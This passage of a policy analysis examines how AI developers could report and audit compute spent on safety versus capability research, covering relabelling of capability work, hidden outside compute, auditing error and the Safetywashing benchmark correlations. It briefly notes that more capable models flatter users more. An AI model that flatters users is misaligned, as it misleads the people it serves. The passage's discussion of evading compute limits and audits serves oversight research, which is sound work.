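Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to get around it. Two of the weaknesses that worry them most are misclassified capability work and the use of compute outside the company, which its own logs would miss. They also warn that executives might lie, or that employees might conspire without their leaders' knowledge. They recommend that each report explicitly state that the company is not misclassifying capability work or using outside compute to get around the limit, which could make executives check more carefully before signing.

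They argue that with stronger auditing, companies could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat. They don't specify in their summary of the auditing measures what the 6% is a percentage of, and the choice of base makes a large difference in their example without a slowdown.

| If the 6% is a share of | Error as a share of all compute | Compared with the 4% for non-capability research |
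|---|---|---|
| All compute | 6% | One and a half times as large |
| Capability research (64%) | 3.8% | About the same size |
| Non-capability research (4%) | 0.24% | About a seventeenth as large |

The 6% is most naturally read as a share of all compute, since the report expresses every other figure that way and hidden compute could affect any category. The possible error would then be larger than the whole non-capability research category, so an auditor could confirm that a developer's report was accurate to within 6% and still not know whether the developer did any non-capability research.

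The same error would do less damage to a limit on capability compute. Suppose a developer reports using 15% of its compute for capability research, which is the limit, but actually uses 21%. In the main case of Gan's model, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its share of compute. Cutting that share from 66% to 15% would therefore reduce the pace to about 48% of its full speed at a given date and level of capability. At 21%, the pace would be about 56%. The developer would gain an unfair advantage, but most of the slowdown would remain.

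A slowdown would also make misclassification more tempting and allow more of it. In Dean and Larsen's example, non-capability research uses 4% of all compute before the slowdown, so relabelling could hide at most that much capability work. After the slowdown, it uses 11%. If all of that were really capability work, the true capability share would be 31% instead of 20%.

The 6% is an estimate for a system that no developer has adopted. Dean and Larsen say they published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

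### Westover and Sheffield's definition

Westover and Sheffield published a definition of "capabilities activities" on the same day as Dean and Larsen and for the same purpose. They require that the definition pass the tests of expert agreement and resistance to reframing described earlier, and that substantially restricting these activities would substantially slow AI progress.

Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would pass all three tests, but Westover and Sheffield exempt some work so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety. They also want outsiders to keep their access to AI models, because it spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They suggest dropping either or both if these exemptions prove too hard to judge.

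They prefer false positives (harmless work counted as capability work) to false negatives (capability work that escapes the limit). They also consider activities that use very little compute too small to matter, so an auditor doesn't have to argue over thousands of minor jobs.

The code-checking project shows why the exemptions might be hard to apply. A company could describe it as narrow safety work or narrow product development, but the company's research agents could also use the model to write better code for the next training run. Since Westover and Sheffield prefer to err toward false positives, the project should probably count as capability work unless the company can show that the model won't speed up the company's own research. A promise to use the model only in the product would be hard to verify.

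Suppose the developer runs a finished model through a million simulated conversations to measure how often it deceives people. Reasonable experts would probably call this safety work. But the developer could later train its next model on the same conversations, which would make them training data. Dean and Larsen's log could capture this because it records whether internal model output feeds into training. However, the developer might decide this only months after publishing the original classification, so there would also need to be a rule for correcting earlier reports.

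Dropping the narrow safety exemption would settle both cases, as long as the developer couldn't claim the product exemption for the code-checking project instead. A developer would then gain nothing by relabelling research as safety, but its deception tests would count against the same limit as its training runs. If the limit were 15% and safety research took 4%, only 11% would remain for improving models. A developer trying to keep up with its rivals would have a reason to cut its safety research first. A separate minimum for safety research could prevent this, but it would bring back the category that the change was meant to remove.

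In August, Lifland and colleagues had proposed that developers use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for "transparent safety", leaving no more than 5% for everything else. The developer would have to publish all the code and outputs from the transparent safety compute, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check whether the developer had published this material instead of deciding whether the work improved safety or capability.

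Requiring developers to publish the research they count as safety replaces a question about purpose with one that outsiders can check. A developer could still put capability research in the safety category, but its competitors would get the results, and anyone could point out an obvious abuse. Published capability research could still do harm, since a new training method could speed up the whole industry. The rule would also need to define its exceptions, because publishing some safety research could help people misuse a model.

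### Committing before anyone knows what safety research can do

A regulator that set minimum shares today wouldn't know how much safety research reduces risk. Gan's model asks how costly that ignorance would be.

The model follows one developer as AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. Danger rises with capability. Some of it depends on how long a model of a given capability is in use, and some comes from each further step in capability. Slowing down therefore extends some of the risk but gives safety research more time to build knowledge that reduces all later risk. At full speed, the main scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan takes this number from the AI Futures Project's judgements and doesn't present it as an estimate of the real risk.

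In Gan's model, a regulator sets the shares of compute that go to capability research, safety research and customers. It can't delay any level of capability by more than 12 months or reduce customers' service beyond a set limit. Gan tests 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works. The regulator chooses a fixed rule without knowing which set is true, and Gan compares that rule with the best fixed rule for each set.

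In the ten cases where safety research doesn't advance capability, committing compute in advance raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points. When safety research also speeds up capability work, the largest increase is 5.9 points under the main limit on lost services, if customers can use the compute that capability research frees at the end of the period.

The gap arises because the regulator misjudges how much safety research will delay AI and reduce customer services. If the research has no effect on capability, the regulator can predict both effects of each allocation. If it also advances capability, the delay is shorter and customers lose less than expected, so a better-informed regulator would have allocated more to safety research. In the model, finding out whether safety research advances capability would eliminate the 5.9-point gap, but finding out whether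 safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

Dual-purpose work therefore causes problems even when nobody is dishonest. They arise in the model even though the regulator sees the allocation correctly, so accurate labels alone wouldn't solve them. Someone would also have to measure how much the safety work advances capability. The model can't be used to estimate how much relabelling a limit would provoke, because its developer has no goals of its own and so no reason to cheat. A commitment that requires little sacrifice can also leave AI unsafe. If danger continues after the 18-month period, the chance of catastrophe can be 99.25% under the chosen rule.

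The model supports limits on capability compute only under some conditions. In the main scenario, taking compute from customers and using it for safety early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and cutting capability research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point. But if capability research takes 65% of all compute, and customers can't use the compute it frees at the end, cutting it lowers the risk by 8.5 points. The 65% share is close to the one in Dean and Larsen's example.

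Gan reports from Anthropic's share-offering document that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. On that basis, the model's results support taking extra safety compute from capability research. But the comparison is rough because the 73% also includes free users, internal use and some safety work. According to the document, Anthropic plans and assesses its compute as a whole instead of by individual workload. The disclosures Dean and Larsen propose would require accounts that the company doesn't appear to keep, and Anthropic's 6% estimate relied on best-effort labels.

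### The debate over limiting capability compute

Leicht accepts that limits on compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but he thinks they are also fairly easy to game. Dean and Larsen largely share this concern, which is why they propose stronger auditing. Whether their proposal would work depends on how much error a regulator can accept. An audit accurate to within 6% of all compute might be enough to enforce a large cut but not a small one.

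Another objection is that better ideas can substitute for chips. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) points out that algorithmic progress is harder to monitor than access to compute. As algorithms improve, any compute that escapes a limit becomes more powerful. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.

If researchers can keep improving their methods while training is on hold, they build up a stock of unused advances, and capability could jump once training resumes. Lifland argues that this is a reason to limit research compute as a whole instead of only large training runs. Dean and Larsen's definition covers experiments on algorithms partly for this reason. But neither definition would do much about an important idea that takes very little compute to test. Westover and Sheffield treat such work as negligible, which makes auditing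 practical but leaves this gap.

Some critics would rather regulate risk directly, because compute is only a proxy for danger and a limit would slow a careful project as much as a reckless one. Lifland and colleagues agree in principle, and their preferred long-term system would cap the risk that each company may create, with independent experts assessing it. But they worry that these assessments would be subjective and would take longer to prepare than a compute limit. A company that failed its assessment would also have to stop some of its work, and an auditor would need compute records to confirm that it had.

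Carlsmith worries that restraint could give ground to authoritarian governments and that international agreements could concentrate power. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This would reduce the disadvantage of acting alone, but it doesn't show that the American lead would survive a long slowdown.

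An agreement between countries would need stronger proof than a domestic rule, since neither side could rely on the other's auditors. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for providing such proof aren't ready to use. Today, a treaty to stop training would probably require countries to shut down data centres. Dean and Larsen's proposal avoids part of this problem by starting with companies that let auditors in.

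Even a well-enforced limit might achieve too little. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable.

### Amodei's second essay

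In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation on 30 November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing the most advanced development. None of the five is a duty to report compute. For pacing, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers limits on research compute more promising.

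Anthropic also announced that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will voluntarily refrain from using the model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Parekh reports that the company is also voluntarily delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Neither step commits Anthropic to publishing regular compute figures. Its closest commitment is a September plan to let embedded evaluators monitor measures such as compute allocation, but it announced no schedule for public reports. Six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month. According to Gan, the accord provides for independent audits of the companies' controls but sets no amount of compute for safety research.

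The 14-day wait depends on the same unsettled boundary between safety and capability research as a limit on compute. Suppose Anthropic's safety researchers use a new model on its third day to improve a method for making models follow instructions. The work could make future models safer and more useful. Whether it breaks the commitment depends on whether "aimed at" refers to the researchers' main purpose or to any capability gain they expect. Dean and Larsen's test would count the work as capability research, while a test of main purpose might not. To verify the wait, an auditor would also need to know which internal jobs used the new model.

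Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days grossly inadequate. Lifland is more positive, partly because the experiment lets Anthropic practise the technique. His group's modelling suggests that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for legislation would delay it by about two months. These are uncertain medians from a group that favours a stricter policy.

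## Comparing definitions on one developer's accounts

A definition of safety work has to be reliable even when developers gain from interpreting it broadly. Dye (2002), in *Classifications Manipulation and Nash Accounting Standards*, modelled this problem for company accounts. His model has two categories, and every company prefers the same one. An official standard sets out what a company must show to qualify for that category, but a company that falls short can still qualify with some effort. Dye calls the cut-off that companies apply in practice the "shadow standard".

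### How the applied standard falls below the written one

Suppose a regulator scores research projects from 0 to 100 by how much of their benefit is to safety. A developer may label a project "safety" if it scores at least 60, and the label is worth 20 units of money to the developer. Inflating a project's score by one point costs the developer 1 unit, perhaps for rewriting proposals and selecting favourable test results.

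A project with a true score of 55 needs 5 units of embellishment to reach the written standard of 60 and brings in 20, so the developer labels it safety. It does the same for a project that scores 45, at a cost of 15. At 40 the cost equals the reward, and below that the developer would lose money. The shadow standard is therefore 40, but a regulator that took the labels at face value would think every project labelled safety scored at least 60.

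The regulator could raise the written standard to 80, which would bring the shadow standard up to 60. But the developer would then have to spend 10 units embellishing a project that scores 70, even though the regulator wants that project to count. If the label later becomes worth 30 units, the shadow standard falls to 50, and the regulator has to raise the written standard to 90 to bring it back to 60. Dye examines when this "standards creep" will occur, and compares the standards set by people who understand companies' reporting environments with those set by people who know less. The "Nash accounting standard" in his title refers to the Nash equilibrium in game theory, where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

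The regulator could instead raise the cost of embellishment, for example through better audits. At 4 units a point, the gap would shrink to 5 points, and a written standard of 65 would be enough to keep the effective standard at 60. In either case, the regulator should judge a definition by which projects would qualify under it rather than by how strict its wording sounds.

In Dye's model, a stricter official standard always raises the shadow standard. Laux and Stocken (2013), in *Accounting Standards, Regulatory Enforcement, and Investment Decisions*, found that it can also backfire. In their model, a manager looks for an investment project and then reports whether its quality meets the standard. If it doesn't, the chance that a regulator proves the report wrong is:

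v + (1 − v) × gap

Here v is how easily the regulator can verify quality, and the gap is how far the project falls short of the standard, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With v at 0.2 and a gap of 0.1, the chance is 28%. Raising the standard by 0.2 widens the gap to 0.3 and raises the chance to 44%, which deters the manager more. If v is 1, the chance is the same for every gap, so a stricter standard adds no deterrence.

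A stricter standard also affects the manager's pay. More projects fall short of it, so the manager expects more penalties and has less reason to search for projects. The company's board then has to offer a larger reward to keep the manager searching, which makes misreporting more tempting. When quality is easy to verify, the added temptation outweighs the deterrence, and a stricter standard without better enforcement lowers the shadow standard.

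The purpose of a research project is hard to verify, so AI safety is probably closer to the case where a stricter standard helps. Even in that case, as the written standard rises, the shadow standard rises more slowly, and managers misreport over a wider range. Laux and Stocken found that the best standard in this case causes some manipulation but leads to better decisions than standards that cause none. They recommend setting standards and enforcement together. Where quality is hard to verify, stronger enforcement lets the standard-setter relax the written rule.

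### Four definitions of safety spending

Another invented developer spends 1,000 units in a year on research and safety work, including compute. Most of this goes to training models and improving algorithms. Preference training teaches a model to give answers people prefer. Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings, and oversight research is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check.

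The table applies four rules to this spending. The broadest counts anything the company calls safety. Another counts work whose main purpose is safety, and a stricter one counts only work with no substantial capability benefit. The narrowest counts only work on a closed list of research topics.

| Item | Units spent | Company's label | Main purpose | No substantial capability benefit | Closed list |
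|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training and algorithms | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference training | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse classifiers | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Oversight research | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| **Counted as safety** | | **300** | **180** | **90** | **60** |
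| **Safety share** | | **30%** | **18%** | **9%** | **6%** |

The choice of items each rule counts is an assumption for this example, and experts could reasonably assign several items differently. With these assignments, the safety share of the same spending ranges from 6% to 30%, depending on the rule.

### Relabelling 5% of model training

Now suppose the developer relabels 5% of its model training spending, or 35 units, as oversight research. The money pays for another code-checking model, built mainly for a coding product.

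| Rule | Share before | Share if the rule admits the 35 units | Increase in the safety figure | Does it admit them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's label | 30% | 33.5% | 12% | Yes |
| Main purpose | 18% | 21.5% | 19% | If the records appear to support the new label |
| No substantial capability benefit | 9% | 12.5% | 39% | Only if the auditor misses the benefit |
| Closed list | 6% | 9.5% | 58% | If a listed topic is loosely worded |

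A stricter definition starts from a smaller figure, so each mistake distorts it more, as the leverage formula predicts.

Under the company's-label rule, the developer can make spending qualify just by labelling it as safety, and an auditor can check only that the label exists and the sums add up. The rule includes all the safety work that the developer wants to count. It is adequate for internal budgeting but can't support a comparison between companies.

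The main-purpose rule requires the developer to give a reason for the work. An auditor would want to know who asked for the code-checking model, what they wrote in the budget request, and which team used the result. A developer that decides in December to relabel the project will struggle to provide this, but one that plans ahead can easily have a safety researcher write the original proposal. The rule also excludes all 120 units of preference training, even if some of that work taught the model to refuse dangerous requests.

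An auditor applying the no-substantial-benefit rule needs evidence of what the project did. The developer could compare how quickly its research agents write working code with and without the new model. If the model makes them much faster, the 35 units don't qualify, whatever the proposal said. Faking this evidence is harder than writing a memo, but the developer runs the comparison and could choose tasks on which the model helps little. The benefit may also appear only after the year's report is out. Someone also has to decide how large a benefit counts as "substantial", which Dean and Larsen also leave unsettled.

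The no-substantial-benefit rule excludes 90 more units of work done mainly for safety than the main-purpose rule does. A developer judged by it would have a reason to favour safety projects with no other use, and might even avoid finding out whether a safety method improves its models.

The strength of the closed list, which looks like the strictest definition, depends on its wording. An entry that reads "oversight research" would cover the code-checking model, since finding errors in an AI system's work is a form of oversight. An entry limited to supervising systems on tasks that the supervisor can't check unaided would probably exclude it. The auditor then has to compare the project's code and results with the entry, which takes technical knowledge but no judgement of motive.

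A closed list of research topics also leaves out safety work that isn't research. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes running experiments on alignment (roughly, getting AI systems to pursue the intended aims), working out what those aims should be and how to measure success, and making a particular system more aligned. The third type includes preparing training data. Under the closed list, a developer could get credit for studying how to make models safer but none for applying the results to the model it sells. The developer would also get no credit for research on topics nobody had thought of when the regulator wrote the list.

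Publishing the individual items would help under any of the four rules. Under the company's-label rule, the developer's total grows by only 12%, but its spending on oversight research doubles, from 35 units to 70. A reader who sees only the total could easily miss that increase.

### Safeguards and their costs

Reporting rules can make up for some of a definition's weaknesses. The most basic rule makes capability the default category, as IFRS 18 does with operating profit. Under the main-purpose rule, the 35 units then stay in capability unless the developer can prove they belong in safety. Genuine safety work with poor records also stays in capability. If the developer can't document a fifth of its 180 units, its safety share falls from 18% to 14.4%.

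Readers can allow for that because they know the direction of the error and can treat the figure as a minimum. The effect on researchers is worse, because exploratory work often begins before anyone can say exactly what it is for, and managers might choose safety projects that are easy to document over more useful ones. Westover and Sheffield accept false positives of this kind because they want to limit capability work, but someone trying to measure safety work has less reason to accept them.

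A regulator could also exclude some kinds of work by name, as US rules do for health insurers. If it excluded any model that a developer sells or uses in its own research, the code-checking model would not count as safety spending, however good the paperwork was. But the exclusion would also remove genuine oversight research that the developer puts to use. If 15 units of that research produced a tool that the developer uses to check its own AI agents, those units would no longer count, and the main-purpose share would fall from 18% to 16.5%.

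The regulator could add an exception for tools that monitor AI agents, but the developer could then describe the code-checking model as one. *Improving Financial Reporting* argues that adding detail to the rulebook creates more loopholes than it closes, and recommends a short set of principles applied with professional judgement. Sunder's *Paradox of Writing Clear Rules* points out that shares and bonds, unlike buildings or cars, are defined by how companies account for them. This makes them unusually easy to redesign around a rule. Research projects are somewhere in between. The chips and hours they use are physical facts, but whether a project counts as oversight or product development can depend on how someone describes it. That is a reason to keep an exclusion list short and tie it to facts such as whether the company sold the model. Judgement alone would not be enough, because AI safety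 has no settled professional practice to guide auditors.

Reporting dual-purpose work separately would avoid forcing every project into one of two categories. The developer could report 9% for safety work with no substantial capability benefit, 21% for dual-purpose work (preference training, evaluations and security) and 70% for capability work. Readers who prefer a broad definition can add the first two figures to get 30%. Dean and Larsen's example similarly puts misuse classifiers on their own line.

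If the developer moves its 35 units into the dual-purpose line, that line rises to 24.5% and the safety line stays at 9%. This seems the most useful of the safeguards, because work left out of the narrow figure remains visible and researchers have less reason to avoid it. However, the regulator has to police two boundaries. The boundary between capability and dual-purpose work would be especially weak, since almost any training run has some safety benefit a developer could cite. If journalists or politicians routinely added the two lines together, the developer would be back under something close to the company's-label rule.

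None of the four definitions stops a developer from leaving costs out of the total. Leaving out 400 units of model training would raise every share by two-thirds, for example from 6% to 10% under the closed list. Requiring the total to cover the same types of cost every year prevents this, but the total also has to include work bought from other companies. Lifland notes that a company could use other companies' models for its own AI research. If the developer bought 200 units of coding work this way, including them would raise the total from 1,000 to 1,200 units and lower the main-purpose share from 18% to 15%.

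The safest total is everything the company spends on AI, including serving customers, but this makes the share harder to interpret. Suppose serving customers costs another 1,000 units this year and 2,000 next year, while research spending stays the same. The main-purpose share would drop from 9% to 6%, although the developer had not cut any safety work. A company could look careless only because its product was popular, so it should publish the amounts as well as the percentages.

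Restating past figures under the new definition keeps them comparable when a developer changes its definition. Otherwise, a switch from the main-purpose rule to the developer's own label would look like a rise in safety work from 18% to 30%. But restating is tedious, and can be impossible if the old records lack a detail the new definition needs. It could also discourage a company from improving a bad definition, especially if the better one would make its earlier claims look inflated. An easier requirement would be to publish one year's figures under both definitions whenever the rule changes.

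A reclassification log would record the 35 units moving from model training to oversight research. The log is easy to keep, but it would miss a project that the developer called oversight research from the start. It can also make people reluctant to correct labels that were honest when applied. A safety project sometimes produces a large capability gain, and its leader ought to move it out of safety. If auditors question every entry, the leader may leave the old label in place. Auditors should therefore treat moves out of safety as routine and concentrate on moves into it.

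A regulator could also avoid a safety category altogether. The simplest option that Lifland and colleagues describe is a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute for running models rather than training them. The developer would gain nothing by relabelling its 35 units. But it would have to stop any safety research that involves training a model, so a pause makes more sense as an emergency measure than as a permanent way to account for safety.

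### Independence from capability as a test

A statistical test might make the no-substantial-benefit rule depend less on judgement. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed defining AI safety as a set of research goals that are empirically separable from general capability. The paper used "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting capability improvements as safety progress, and tested which safety benchmarks could be used to do this.

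They first gave 26 chat models capability scores based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge. To calculate the scores, they standardised the results and took the first principal component, which is the weighted combination along which the models differ most. It captured about 71% of the variation. For each safety benchmark, they then measured how closely the models' ranking on that benchmark matched their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, zero means they have no relationship, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

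The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The table shows some of the results, with scores arranged so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
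| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A developer could raise its score on the first four benchmarks just by training a larger model. The researchers found it hard to predict which benchmarks this would be true of, and thought arguments about whether a topic was "really" safety were a poor guide.

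The test still doesn't show which costs belong in a safety figure, because a benchmark's correlation shows whether more capable models tend to score higher on it, not whether a project that raises the score makes models more capable. TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions, has a high correlation, but a project could make models less likely to repeat them without improving the models at anything else. Another project could raise scores on a benchmark with a low correlation by a method that also speeds up capability research.

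The test would exclude the invented developer's preference training, as the no-substantial-benefit rule does. If the auditor judged the 35 units of genuine oversight research by QuALITY, the test would exclude them too, reducing the safety share from 9% to 5.5%. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the argument that oversight methods could solve distinct safety problems, but reply that the field's benchmarks don't separate those problems from capability. This criticism of the benchmarks is fair, but it is a poor reason to classify a researcher's salary as capability spending. The test also couldn't be applied to interpretability work that produces no benchmark score.

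A test would have to exclude only strong positive correlations with capability, rather than require strict independence from it. Sycophancy correlates strongly with capability, but in the undesirable direction, because the more capable models flattered users more. Building more capable models won't solve that problem, so work on it is a good candidate for safety research.

A developer could also look for a measure that passes. The researchers examined calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Its correlation with the accuracy of chat models was 95.5% on one common measure, the Brier score, but only 20.1% on another, the root mean squared calibration error. The Brier score is a reasonable way to compare methods on a single model, but across models it mostly tracks accuracy.

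Adding noise to a benchmark would also lower its measured correlation with capabilities. If chance accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 80% would appear as about 40%. A short, badly designed test could pass for that reason alone, and Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. In Dye's terms, a developer could use such a test to meet the official standard cheaply.

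The 40% line is also less exact than it looks. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to almost 70%, and the real uncertainty is larger because several of the models came from the same families. The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier. Once most new models score near the top of a benchmark, the remaining differences are largely chance, so its correlation with capability will fall even though it is no better a test of safety.

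The word "safetywashing" has since been used without this statistical test. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, applies it to a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so commercial pressure would lead auditors to approve models on weak grounds. His objection is about approving models, but auditors asked to certify that a project has no substantial capability benefit could face similar pressure.

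Correlations are more useful for checking claims about results than for classifying costs. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting a higher score on one version of a bias benchmark as a safety result. Scores on that version had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and the benchmark's creators had included it only to contrast with the version that tests for bias. The researchers recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. If the invented developer announced that its 180 units of safety work had raised a benchmark score, readers could ask how much the score would have risen anyway because of the 700 units it spent making the model more capable.
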